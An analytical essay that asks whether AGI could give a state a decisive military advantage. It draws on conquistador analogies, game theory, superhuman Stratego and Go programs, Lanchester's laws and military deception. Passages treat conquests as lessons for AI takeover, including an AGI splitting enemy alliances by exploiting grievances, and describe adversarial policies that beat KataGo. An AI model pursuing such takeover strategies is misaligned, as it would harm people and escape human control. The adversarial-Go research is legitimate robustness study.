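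Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed its emperor, and ruled through a series of puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

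Kokotajlo accepts that technology helped these men but doubts that it was enough. He questions whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He suspects that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. They seemed to know whom they could recruit, when they could break a promise, and how much the local people would tolerate. An AGI might get a similar advantage from intelligence.

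Readers objected that disease explained the conquests better. One, citing the historians Charles Mann and Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond, attributed them mainly to smallpox and other Old World diseases. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, and the resulting struggle for the throne became a civil war. The reader added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or the Incas, because Africans had immunity to the same diseases.

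Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso is his best answer to the concern about disruption, because plague played no part in the Portuguese victories. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he still failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

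The other objection is that the Spaniards were a small part of the armies that won. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. So at least 98% of his army was local, and it was about as large as the Aztec army. Gardiner also warns in *The Aztec Empire*, a student's history essay, that Spanish writers presented the conquest in ways that justified themselves. Their accounts of Spanish cunning therefore call for some caution.

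Kokotajlo treats Cortés's recruitment of allies as part of the explanation for his success, since an AGI could recruit allies too. The Tlaxcalans were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and Cortés gave them an opportunity. He did not need to persuade them to act against their core interests, which Weisiger doubts any message could do. An AGI that was good at finding such grievances might split an enemy's alliances without superhuman propaganda.

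Still, the attackers do not seem to have had a decisive advantage in any of these conquests. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses. Inca rebels later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Spain did not fully control the region until 1572. No careful government would have approved either expedition. The Aztecs and Incas also knew almost nothing about their attackers, while today's great powers watch each other constantly. The cases are good evidence that a weaker side can sometimes win through better judgement, but not that it can count on doing so.

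### A lead of months, and Bostrom's stronger claim

Proponents argue that the first mover may not need many years of weapons research or factory building, because AGI could speed up the work. When two states progress at the normal rate, a six-month lead rarely matters much in war. But if the leader's AI makes its research ten times faster, it can make five years of normal progress in the six months before the rival gets started. In an intelligence explosion, the gap would keep widening.

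Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be the difference between having roughly human-level AI and having AI that is substantially superhuman. Even before they were widely used, the superhuman systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten every opposing leader with a small number of drones, or design a disease for which only the attacker had a cure. These methods need few factories. But hacking on that scale would have to get past protections that Weisiger expects to hold, such as air gaps.

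The usual name for this kind of lead, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines it as having enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination".

A decisive strategic advantage is different from being able to win a war. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 but was nowhere near dominating the world. Forethought points out that a country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without fighting, by outgrowing everyone else. Bostrom's term describes what an actor could do, whether or not the actor knows it or is willing to try, and that distinction matters a great deal for a government considering an attack.

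The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 is a useful test of the idea. In a discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third, applying a point of Bostrom's about risk, said that American leaders would probably not have tried if they had seen a 50% chance of global dominance and a 50% chance of destruction. The United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage in 1945, but historians still can't be sure, and neither could American leaders at the time.

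Bostrom was also thinking about small groups, which would need a much larger gain in productivity than a large country would. In the discussion, it was estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to compete with the rest of the world. A country that produced a quarter of the world's output would match everyone else combined if it became three times more productive.

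The case depends on how fast AI progresses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in Grace's discussion that very fast progress, especially if it surprised most of the world, would give someone a decisive strategic advantage. Without such rapid progress, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

A lead of months would also be easy to lose. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the essential algorithms, some of which a person could explain in an hour's call. It might even steal a finished system. He also wants the leader to be able to slow down, perhaps for six months, to make sure its AI is safe, but that would use up a six-month lead.

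### Where the two sides actually disagree

Weisiger mostly imagines AGI added to today's armed forces, with their vulnerable drones and limited supplies. Aschenbrenner focuses mainly on what AGI would invent and how many factories it would build. Evidence from Ukraine is useful for judging Weisiger's scenario but much less useful for judging Aschenbrenner's.

Weisiger says that we can't predict what a wonder-weapon would look like, but argues that it would face the same kinds of constraints as earlier weapons. Aschenbrenner also says that the most important inventions would be ones we can't yet imagine, but he expects them to remove those constraints. Neither can support his view with details of a weapon that nobody has thought of. Such a weapon could still exist, but Fearon objects that believers can't simply assume whatever capabilities they like.

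Weisiger and Aschenbrenner may also be talking about different years. Weisiger is most sceptical about the first military AGI and allows for larger benefits in the longer term. Aschenbrenner describes superintelligence after a lead of perhaps two years. An attack could be too dangerous in the year a state builds AGI but much safer three years later, if the state has kept its lead and its rival has not acted.

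Weisiger and his opponents would still disagree even if they accepted the same timetable. He thinks an unpredictable enemy limits what intelligence can win in war, while they expect the smarter side to find moves that the enemy didn't know existed. He also thinks countermeasures and heavy losses of machines would wear down the advantage from any innovation, but they think new weapons could arrive faster than the countermeasures and in large enough numbers to absorb the losses. Some of them also believe that armies that keep humans in control will lose to armies that don't.

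Nuclear weapons may be the most important point of dispute. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors, tiny drones and vast numbers of interceptors could probably disarm a nuclear power, but Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying this.

Bostrom and Weisiger disagree about what the winner would get. Bostrom's "complete world domination" requires the losers to obey or be unable to resist. Weisiger doubts that military power, even with a nuclear monopoly, can reliably produce that result.

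## How much a smarter side can win against an unpredictable enemy

Weisiger's claim that even a perfect intelligence would often lose rests on a result from game theory. A game simple enough to solve by hand shows how strong that result is and what it depends on.

### Two routes and one reserve

In an invented example, an attacker can advance through a forest or across a plain. The defender has one reserve, which can guard either route but not both, and each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

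| | Defender guards the forest | Defender guards the plain |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through the forest | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Attack across the plain | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Neither side has a single safe plan. If the attacker always used the forest, the defender would guard it and stop the attack nine times in ten. If the defender always guarded the forest, the attacker would cross the plain and win six times in ten. Both therefore do best with a mixed strategy, choosing between the forest and the plain at random with set probabilities.

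Let q be the probability that the defender guards the forest. The attacker's chance of success is then

forest: 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

plain: 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.3q

The attacker will take whichever route offers the better chance, so the defender wants to make that chance as low as possible. As q rises, the attacker's chance falls in the forest and rises on the plain, so the defender does best where the two are equal. That happens at q = 6/11, or about 55%, which gives the attacker a chance of about 46% on either route.

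The attacker can do the same calculation. If it uses the forest with probability p, its chance of success is 0.6 − 0.5p when the defender guards the forest and 0.3 + 0.6p when the defender guards the plain. These are equal when p = 3/11, or about 27%, which again gives a chance of 0.46. The attacker uses the forest only about a quarter of the time, even though its best odds are there, because the threat of an attack there is enough to keep the defender's reserve in the forest more than half the time.

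The figure of 0.46 is the value of the game, the average result each side can guarantee itself when both play as well as possible. A superintelligence would find the right mix faster than a lieutenant working by hand, but it could not raise the attacker's chance of winning as long as the defender mixes correctly and the numbers in the table hold.

Some military choices don't call for randomness. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (McCarthy, Dahan and White, 2024) models a whole campaign as a game in which commanders repeatedly decide which objectives to attack or reinforce, and taking one objective changes the odds at others. In its case study of a fictional war, the two sides often do best by randomizing their choices. But the paper also proves that if each side has one commander fighting along a single line of objectives, both sides have a best plan that involves no chance. Unpredictability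 helps a defender only when the attacker can choose where or how to strike.

### A coin flipped in private

In his chapter of the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, James Fearon argues that randomness limits what any AI could know. He imagines a general who chooses between several lines of attack by flipping coins in private. An AGI could not foresee the choice, at least "until the order goes out". Exact measurements of the toss could in principle reveal how the coin would land, but the AGI would not have them. Fearon also considers an AGI that could secretly control the generals, and replies that this power would cause problems far beyond the military.

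He is right about the coin, but it hides only the defender's choice, not the vehicles once they start moving. In the two-route game, an attacker that could see the reserve before attacking would take the other route. It would win 60% of the time if the reserve was in the forest and 90% if it was on the plain. A defender that knew the enemy was watching would always guard the forest, limiting the attacker to 60%. If the defender didn't know and kept to its old mix, the attacker would win about 74% of the time.

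The defender can also gain from watching. If it could see the attacking army gather before committing the reserve, the attacker's best option would be the plain, with only a 0.30 chance of winning. So with the same armies and ground, the attacker's chance could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60, depending on which side has to reveal its choice first.

AGI could help an attacker see the enemy's forces and hide its own. How much that matters depends on the kind of force. A hacker choosing between two networks can keep the choice secret until the attack begins, but an armoured division first has to move into position, where the enemy may see it. A defender that relies on randomness needs at least one way to regain some secrecy: decoys, camouflage, or keeping its reserve where it could reach either route at the last moment.

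### Predictable defenders

Real defenders may not mix correctly. Suppose the defender in the example prefers open country and guards the plain 80% of the time. An attacker that noticed would always go through the forest and win 74% of the time. Game theorists measure such mistakes by exploitability, the amount an opponent can gain by responding optimally to them. This defender's exploitability is 0.74 minus 0.46, or about 0.28.

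To get that gain, the attacker has to become predictable itself. If the defender has only been pretending to favour the plain, or realises its mistake in time, the attacker will meet the reserve in the forest and its chance of winning will fall to 10%. An attacker that keeps to its own best mix avoids this risk, but it wins only 46% of the time, even against a defender that makes mistakes.

An AGI would probably be good at finding habits in an enemy's past behaviour if it had enough examples. A country that has not fought a major war for decades provides few, though its exercises and published doctrine would help. French planning before 1940 was so consistent that an analyst could have found its patterns with little statistical analysis.

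### Changing the numbers

The attacker can also improve the odds in the table. Suppose its engineers invent a weapon that halves every chance of failure. An attack through a guarded forest, for example, now fails 45% of the time instead of 90%. Each side's best mix stays the same, so the defender is as unpredictable as before, but the value of the game rises from 0.46 to 0.73, which means the defender loses almost three times in four.

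An improvement on one route can be worth more if the enemy doesn't know about it. Suppose the attacker secretly develops vehicles that raise its chance of success in a guarded forest from 0.1 to 0.5. A defender who still believes the old table will keep guarding the forest 55% of the time, and an attack there will succeed 68% of the time. Once the defender finds out, it should guard the forest 86% of the time, which lowers the attacker's chance of success to 56%. The attacker will probably lose the part of its advantage that comes from secrecy the first time it uses the vehicles.

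Inventing a new option can help even more. If the attacker found a third route on which it would win 80% of the time wherever the defender placed its reserve, its chance of winning would rise to 80%, even if it announced its plan in advance.

Smaller changes in what a force can do also matter. Game theorists study some of them with Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their forces between several battlefields at the same time, and the larger force wins each one. Suppose each side has six units and needs to win two battlefields out of three. One side can divide its units freely, but the other has to keep them in two blocks of three. The flexible side can send four units to a battlefield chosen at random and one to each of the others. If the blocks go to different battlefields, the four units have a two-thirds chance of meeting one of them. When they do, they beat it, and a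 single unit takes the empty battlefield. If both blocks go to the same battlefield, the flexible side wins the other two. So it wins at least two-thirds of the time, even though the sides are equally strong and it doesn't know where the enemy will be.

*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, a 2021 study for RAND by Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, compared forces of many small units with forces of fewer large ones. The small units had an advantage, but it faded as the forces grew, presumably because an army with a hundred large units can also split itself into many small parts. The advantage lasted at any size when units had several different capabilities whose effects differed from one battlefield to another. AGI might be much better than a human staff at matching thousands of varied units to battlefields.

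Intelligence can also help by revealing unknown probabilities. *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) describes an attacking general and a defending general who each choose between a route over hills and a route through a valley. A storm would destroy an attacking army in the hills, and neither general knows how likely a storm is. In Konczer's solution, each general plans against the belief about the weather that would cause him the most regret. The defender then guards the hills 29% of the time, and the attacker takes the hill route 59% of the time. The attacker's chance of winning is 54% on a calm day and 12% on a stormy one.

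Now suppose only the attacker can forecast the weather, and the defender keeps to the same mix. The attacker should take the hills on calm days and the valley on stormy days, and its chances rise to 71% and 29%. It gains by knowing more about the conditions they will both fight in, though it can't predict the defender any better than before.

### Many small fights and one large one

A small advantage in each engagement becomes a large advantage in the war if there are enough engagements. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning each engagement, the engagements are independent, and whichever side wins most of them wins the war. The better side then has about an 85% chance of winning a war of 25 engagements, and about a 98% chance of winning a war of 101.

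Weisiger is right that no plan is sure to beat a competent enemy. But an attacker doesn't need a sure plan for each engagement if it can fight a hundred of them and withstand losing forty. Weisiger doesn't discuss this, which weakens his argument.

However, independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 60% is an average of two possibilities. There is a 75% chance that the side's methods work and it wins 70% of engagements, and a 25% chance that the enemy has found a flaw in them and it wins only 30%. Its chance of winning most of 101 engagements is then about 0.75, and fighting a thousand more would not raise it. A force of identical machines could be especially exposed to this risk, because they would all share any flaw the enemy found.

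The advantage also shrinks if every part of a plan has to work. An operation with 25 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, has only a 60% chance of succeeding. A surprise attack that must destroy every target on a list is much more like this than like a long series of small air battles.

A state that stakes its survival on one attack can't rely on its average chances, because it has only one attempt. If its plan has a 60% chance of success, it also has a 40% chance of ruin. Germany took this kind of gamble in 1940, when it committed all its armour to a single offensive.

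Planners of a single attack also have no way to check their odds. Fearon points out that a national air traffic system produces data every day, whereas nobody can rehearse a major military operation against the real enemy, so planners have to rely on models full of assumptions and simplifications. AGI might improve these models, but he thinks it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or "in fact highly misleading". A long series of engagements largely solves this problem, because after 101 of them a side knows its true success rate to within about ten percentage points, but an attacker can't learn this rate without fighting.

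### Programs that play with hidden information

Games offer the best evidence of how far skilled people fall short of perfect play when their opponent can't see everything, because programs and people have played each other thousands of times under the same rules.

In poker, players know only their own cards and have to bluff. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI found unexpected strategies, the program Libratus beat champion players at two-player poker in 2017. It made aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level play at the time. The rules allowed anyone to bet that way, but professionals had missed the strategy even though they had every reason to look for an advantage.

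Stratego is closer to war than poker is, and it hides far more information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and an opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. The player who captures the enemy's flag wins. A Stratego player faces more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, compared with 1,326 possible opposing hands in two-player Texas hold'em.

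*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. It learned by playing about 160 million games against itself, which cost less than $8,000. It then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one. Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up at the world championship, says that margins at the highest level are very small.

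Niemeijer had advantages that an enemy in war might not have. The games took three weeks, so he had time to study the program between them, and he knew that it would not adapt to him. He also had money at stake in every game. Still, he found no weakness that he could use more than once.

The program did less well at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side and more bluffing. It beat Niemeijer 31 games to 14, with five draws. He had already played 50 games against a weaker version that tended to set up its pieces the same way.

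Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent on an online war game. Players raise armies, seize territory and search for the enemy's general, but can see only their own land and what is next to it. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial. Part of its advantage may come from speed, because both sides move at the same time, every half second. The table compares the results, with each draw counted as half a win.

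| Game | Opponents | Wins–losses–draws | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 15–1–4 | 85% |
| Stratego | Players at the 2025 world championship | 38–2–0 | 95% |
| Barrage Stratego | Niemeijer | 31–14–5 | 67% |
| Generals.io | All rated opponents | 946–201–0 | 82.5% |
| Generals.io | Humans rated 100 or higher | 110–48–0 | 69.6% |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest humans | 189–67–0 | 73.8% |
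| Generals.io | The other | 32–18–0 | 64% |

In some of these games, the best humans still beat superhuman programs about a third of the time, which supports Weisiger. The reason, according to Sokota and colleagues, is the one he would expect. Strong play in Stratego requires a lot of randomness, so competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess. But how often the programs lose varies widely, and a program that loses one game in twenty to the best player alive is not losing "a significant portion of the time".

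A program's losses may also reflect its own weaknesses rather than a limit set by the game. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, won 19 games and lost nine at the 2023 world championship, a win rate of 68%. Results within two years showed that skill could achieve more than that, even in such a random game.

These results may seem to conflict with the two-route example, where an attacker that keeps to its best mix gains nothing from a defender's mistakes. Stratego treats both players alike, so a human who played perfectly would score 50% on average against any program. Niemeijer scored 15% against a program that was not trying to predict him.

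The defender in the example has only two options, and both are sensible. But a Stratego player makes a long series of moves, and in many positions most of the possible moves are bad. Each bad move helps the opponent, even one that isn't looking for patterns. A player who moved pieces at random would be impossible to predict and would lose almost every game. Being unpredictable protects a player only if the choice is between good options, and in a complicated game it takes skill to know which options are good.

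All these games start with equal forces, but wars rarely do. In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, a superhuman program, with a head start of two stones. This was worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours for each game. Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by choosing an opening that left less of the board to fight over, which made it harder for KataGo to catch up. He won the decider by 11.5 points, according to the Hong Kong newspaper report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026). So a large enough lead in material can make up for inferior skill, especially if the weaker player keeps things simple.

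### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, both players can see the whole board, so no hidden information protects the weaker side. Programs have played Go better than any human for about a decade, yet researchers have found a way for much weaker players to beat them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes a program trained only to beat the Go AI KataGo. The program was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could defeat it, but it learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which the program then surrounded and captured. KataGo did not recognise the danger, though human players easily learn to. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Two perfect players who took turns going first would each win half their games, so KataGo's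 exploitability (how far an opponent's win rate can rise above one half) was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

People could also use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned it and beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games on a public server, according to the project's *Human games* page.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. The two that trained the program on known attacks were good at stopping those attacks, but none of the three withstood a new attacker trained against it.

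- After KataGo's own retraining, new attackers won 65% of games against the version of December 2023 and 56% against the version of May 2024, even though the newer version was searching 16 times as deeply before each move.
- The researchers then put another copy through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to fix them. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at its deepest search, after using about a quarter as much computing power in training.
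- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. It lost 78% of games to a version of the same attack.

These results support Weisiger's warning about blind spots. They also suggest that patching one weakness does little to prevent the next. Deeper search did help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that it cut one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo from 65% to 27%.

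However, the attackers had a great advantage because they could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and see how it would respond to any position. An army can't do this to an enemy's command system unless it has stolen a copy. Even then, the enemy could change the system during the war. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but did not test any.

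Ataraxos may be a better guide to military systems than KataGo, because it had to learn to bluff and to hide its intentions. Niemeijer's failure to exploit it in 20 games is some evidence that it has no serious weakness, but not strong evidence. Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a program specifically to beat it, and nobody has reported doing that with Ataraxos.

### From games to war

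Ataraxos learned from 160 million games in which the pieces behaved exactly as they would in the match. Sokota and colleagues say their methods make AI practical for problems that have fast, accurate simulators. Some parts of war meet this condition, such as a duel between two aircraft whose performance both sides know well, but a war between great powers does not. McCarthy and colleagues propose asking wargamers, planners and weapons experts to estimate the chance that an attack will succeed. If those estimates are wrong, the program will find strategies that work well in the simulated war but not necessarily in the real one.

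AGI might need less practice than these programs did, because it could reason from history, physics and intelligence reports. People already learn this way, and no general has fought even a thousand battles. But a system that learns this way has had less chance to discover its mistakes, so high win rates in games are not good evidence that it would do as well in war.

On the other hand, fixed rules limit how much a smarter player can do. Ataraxos can't build a piece that outranks all the others, look behind the enemy's pieces or bribe the opponent. A state with AGI could try to do the military equivalent of all three. Libratus surprised professionals with a kind of bet that had always been legal, and war has far more possible moves than poker. If anything, the games understate how much a large lead in intelligence could help a side that had time to invent and build things.

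War also has moves that favour the weaker side and don't exist in Stratego. A country can find an ally, retreat into a larger area or threaten destruction that would hurt both sides, and it will look hardest for such options when it is losing.

### What the mixed-strategy argument proves

When two sides have opposed interests and both the options and the odds are known, each side can, by a theorem of game theory, guarantee itself a certain average result, called the value of the game. A defender does this by choosing at random among its options with the right probabilities, and even a superintelligent attacker can't push it below that level. This rules out one popular picture of AGI at war, in which the machine wins because it always knows what the enemy will do next.

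The theorem does not determine the value, which depends on the numbers in the table. It was 0.46 in the first example. The attacker's chances could instead be 0.90 in the forest if the defender guards it and 0.99 if not, and 0.92 and 0.97 on the plain. Both sides should still mix, but a perfectly unpredictable defender would lose about 94% of the time. Weisiger infers from enemies' use of mixed strategies that a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time. This does not follow unless the odds are also fairly even, which depends on weapons, terrain and numbers.

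His argument also depends on how well real enemies mix their strategies. The best human players of Stratego and Generals.io fall well short of perfect play, even after years of practice with simple rules and instant feedback. Commanders have much less practice and much more to think about, so they would probably make larger mistakes, which an army with AGI could exploit. A defender could reduce the gap by using AI to choose its mix of strategies, and it would not need AGI if the problem was simple enough to write down.

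A decisive advantage requires a high and knowable probability of victory. When the odds are close to even, outguessing a competent enemy can't make victory that likely or predictable. An attacker would have to make the odds lopsided before the fighting began, with better weapons, greater numbers or a view of the enemy's forces that the enemy could not block.

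## Whether better decisions overcome numbers, defences and countermeasures

An attacker that can't reliably outguess the enemy can still try to build forces so much better that outguessing it matters less. Against a peer, the attacker would have to beat larger numbers of ordinary machines, break through defences the enemy had time to prepare, and keep its lead once the enemy began to respond.

### Three hundred machines against 950

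The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the best-known mathematics of quality and quantity around the time of the First World War. Suppose x machines fight y enemy machines, and any machine can fire at any enemy. If each of the x destroys a enemies per hour and each of the y destroys b, then

dy/dt = −ax

dx/dt = −by

It follows that ax² − by² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of effectiveness times numbers squared wins. This result is called Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

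The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) applies this law to aircraft flown by AI. ScienceBlog's summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won*, gives the example of 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy drone, against 950 drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win, and about 304 survive (the square root of the difference).

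The result reverses if the battle is a series of duels, in which extra machines can't join the fight until others are lost. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, which is Lanchester's linear law. The fighters have 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, so they win, losing only about 106 of their 300.

Much depends on what "nine times as effective" means. If the fighters destroy nine drones for each fighter lost, however many drones they face, the linear law applies. Under the square law, they achieve that ratio only against an equal number of drones. Against 950 drones, they destroy 2.8 for each fighter lost at first, and a total of 646 by the time all 300 fighters are lost.

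Burdette and colleagues also cite Germany's Me 262 jet, which in 1945 was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. By the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match it. They suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can get over a sophisticated peer. They add that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The table shows what these figures imply if the expensive aircraft is nine times as effective as the cheap one.

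| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap aircraft needed to match each expensive one | 3 | 9 |
| Cost of the cheap force compared with the expensive one | 64% | 191% |
| Result of 300 against 950 | The 950 win, with about 304 left | The 300 win, with about 194 left |

Under the square law, the cheap force wins and saves money, but under the linear law it would cost nearly twice as much as the force it was trying to match.

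Good command can also change the result without changing the machines. Suppose the 300 fighters fought the drones in two separate battles, against 475 each time. Even under the square law, the fighters would win both battles and have about 200 left. An AGI that could repeatedly catch parts of the enemy's force alone would gain a lot from better decisions, but the enemy would be trying to stay together, or to catch the fighters divided.

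### What real air battles show

*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, by Horwood, MacKay and Price, tested Lanchester's square law on records from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. It concluded that air combat does not follow the law, although Lanchester had expected it to.

For each side, they estimated the exponent to which its numbers must be raised to give its fighting strength. The square law predicts an exponent of 2 and the linear law 1. In the Battle of Britain, the exponent was 0.8 for the Royal Air Force and 1.3 for the Luftwaffe. In the Pacific, it was 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese. Doubling the number of German aircraft therefore multiplied their strength by about 2.5, and doubling the number of British aircraft multiplied theirs by about 1.7. The square law predicts a factor of four for both. The balance of numbers explained less than 5% of the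 variation in the ratio of losses.

The attackers had the higher exponent in both campaigns. Horwood and colleagues explain that a defender who can hide part of its force gains an advantage, which in the Battle of Britain made each British aircraft worth about 1.6 times what its individual quality would suggest. Their best data, on individual engagements over Vietnam, show the same pattern. American losses did not depend significantly on how many aircraft either side had, but North Vietnamese losses to American fighters rose with the number of aircraft on each side. The North Vietnamese therefore did better by sending up a few aircraft at a time.

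A defender may not need to destroy many attackers. In the Falklands War of 1982, people feared that Argentina's aircraft outnumbered the British Sea Harriers by about ten to one. But the sight of two patrolling Harriers was often enough to make Argentine pilots drop their bombs and go home.

The evidence from ground combat doesn't support the square law either. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, says nobody has yet found empirical support for Lanchester's theory, or for the familiar rule that attackers must outnumber defenders three to one.

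If future drones fight as crewed aircraft did, quality can make up for quantity more than the RAND example suggests. That would help a first mover with fewer but better machines. However, the same records show that defenders gain from hiding and fighting in small groups, which would help the first mover's victim.

A human pilot can lose sight of most of the enemy, but drones that share sensor data might all have a target all the time, as Lanchester assumed. Better AI could therefore make numbers more important than they were in 1940. The nine-to-one ceiling is also uncertain, because it is based on what human designers and pilots have achieved. Even under the square law, a force whose machines were each 100 times as effective as the enemy's could beat an enemy with less than ten times as many machines.

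Lanchester also assumed a steady stream of fire, whereas missiles and attack drones arrive in bursts. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes wrote equations for fire that arrives in bursts, and Davis (2025) applies them to drones in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. In Hughes's model, the number of ships a fleet loses equals the number of accurate missiles it fails to shoot down, divided by the number of hits needed to put one ship out of action.

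Suppose each ship can fire six accurate missiles, shoot down two incoming ones, and sinks after two hits. If four ships fire first at a fleet of six, they send 24 missiles. The six ships shoot down 12, and the other 12 are enough to sink them all. But if the six fire first, they sink all four without loss. In such a battle, finding the enemy first can matter more than numbers, and AGI might be very good at that. But the attacker may not know beforehand which side will find the other first, and therefore which fleet will be sunk.

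### Hiding from a smarter enemy

Around 2000, the American admiral Bill Owens predicted that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Many people now expect AI to achieve this by combining data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal argue that AI could help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is searching. They imagine "fog of war machines", programs that would plan deception automatically.

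Burdette and colleagues describe how such a program could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, and move troops when no satellite was overhead. It could even reveal some real forces if that would add to the confusion. Armies have often deceived each other brilliantly, but their efforts were haphazard and relied on talented amateurs, whereas a program could plan deception continuously. Lawyers are already preparing for this. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) discusses who would be responsible if a deceived army hit civilians by mistake.

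The hider also has better data. It can measure exactly what its own tanks look like to every type of sensor, while the finder has to learn from examples that are scarce, noisy and perhaps fake.

The RAND argument relies partly on mathematics. To build one picture from several sensors, a computer must decide which reports refer to the same object. If two sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to match their reports. With three sensors, there are about 13 trillion. A standard method can match two sets of reports quickly without trying every combination, so the large numbers alone don't prove that the problem is hard. But with three or more sensors, the problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every large case, and most experts believe that none exists. Burdette and colleagues infer that no amount of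 computing power can guarantee an answer in time to be useful.

That result is correct but weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and typical ones may be much easier. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also NP-hard, yet ordinary software finds nearly the shortest route through thousands of them. Similarly, a commander only needs a picture good enough to hit most of the important targets. Geist and Blumenthal accept that the systems of 2019 worked fairly well when there was little noise or clutter, although their performance fell quickly in harder conditions.

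An enemy will try to create those harder conditions, so worst cases matter more in war than in planning deliveries. But the mathematics doesn't show how many decoys this would take or whether an army could afford them.

Missing information sets a firmer limit. If a decoy looks the same as a tank to every sensor, no intelligence can use the sensor data alone to tell them apart. In practice there will usually be small differences, and an AI's accuracy will depend on how much they reveal. Suppose an army hides 100 tanks among 900 decoys. If the attacker's AI classifies each object correctly 95% of the time, it will pick out 140 objects, of which 95 are tanks. An attacker with plenty of cheap drones could hit all 140. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, it will pick out 420 objects, of which 60 are tanks, and the attacker will waste six out of seven shots on decoys.

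AGI would help most against decoys that differ from real targets in ways human analysts miss. Davis points out that inflatable tanks fooled the Germans in the Second World War, but a convincing decoy today also has to disturb the ground, give off the right heat and emit the right signals. Each extra requirement makes decoys more expensive and gives a clever analyst something else to check.

Geist and Blumenthal do not expect better deception to favour either attack or defence consistently. An attacker could use it to hide the build-up for an offensive, and a defender could use it to hide reserves. They expect countries to lose all ability to judge the military balance, which would be bad for an attacker that needs to know its odds.

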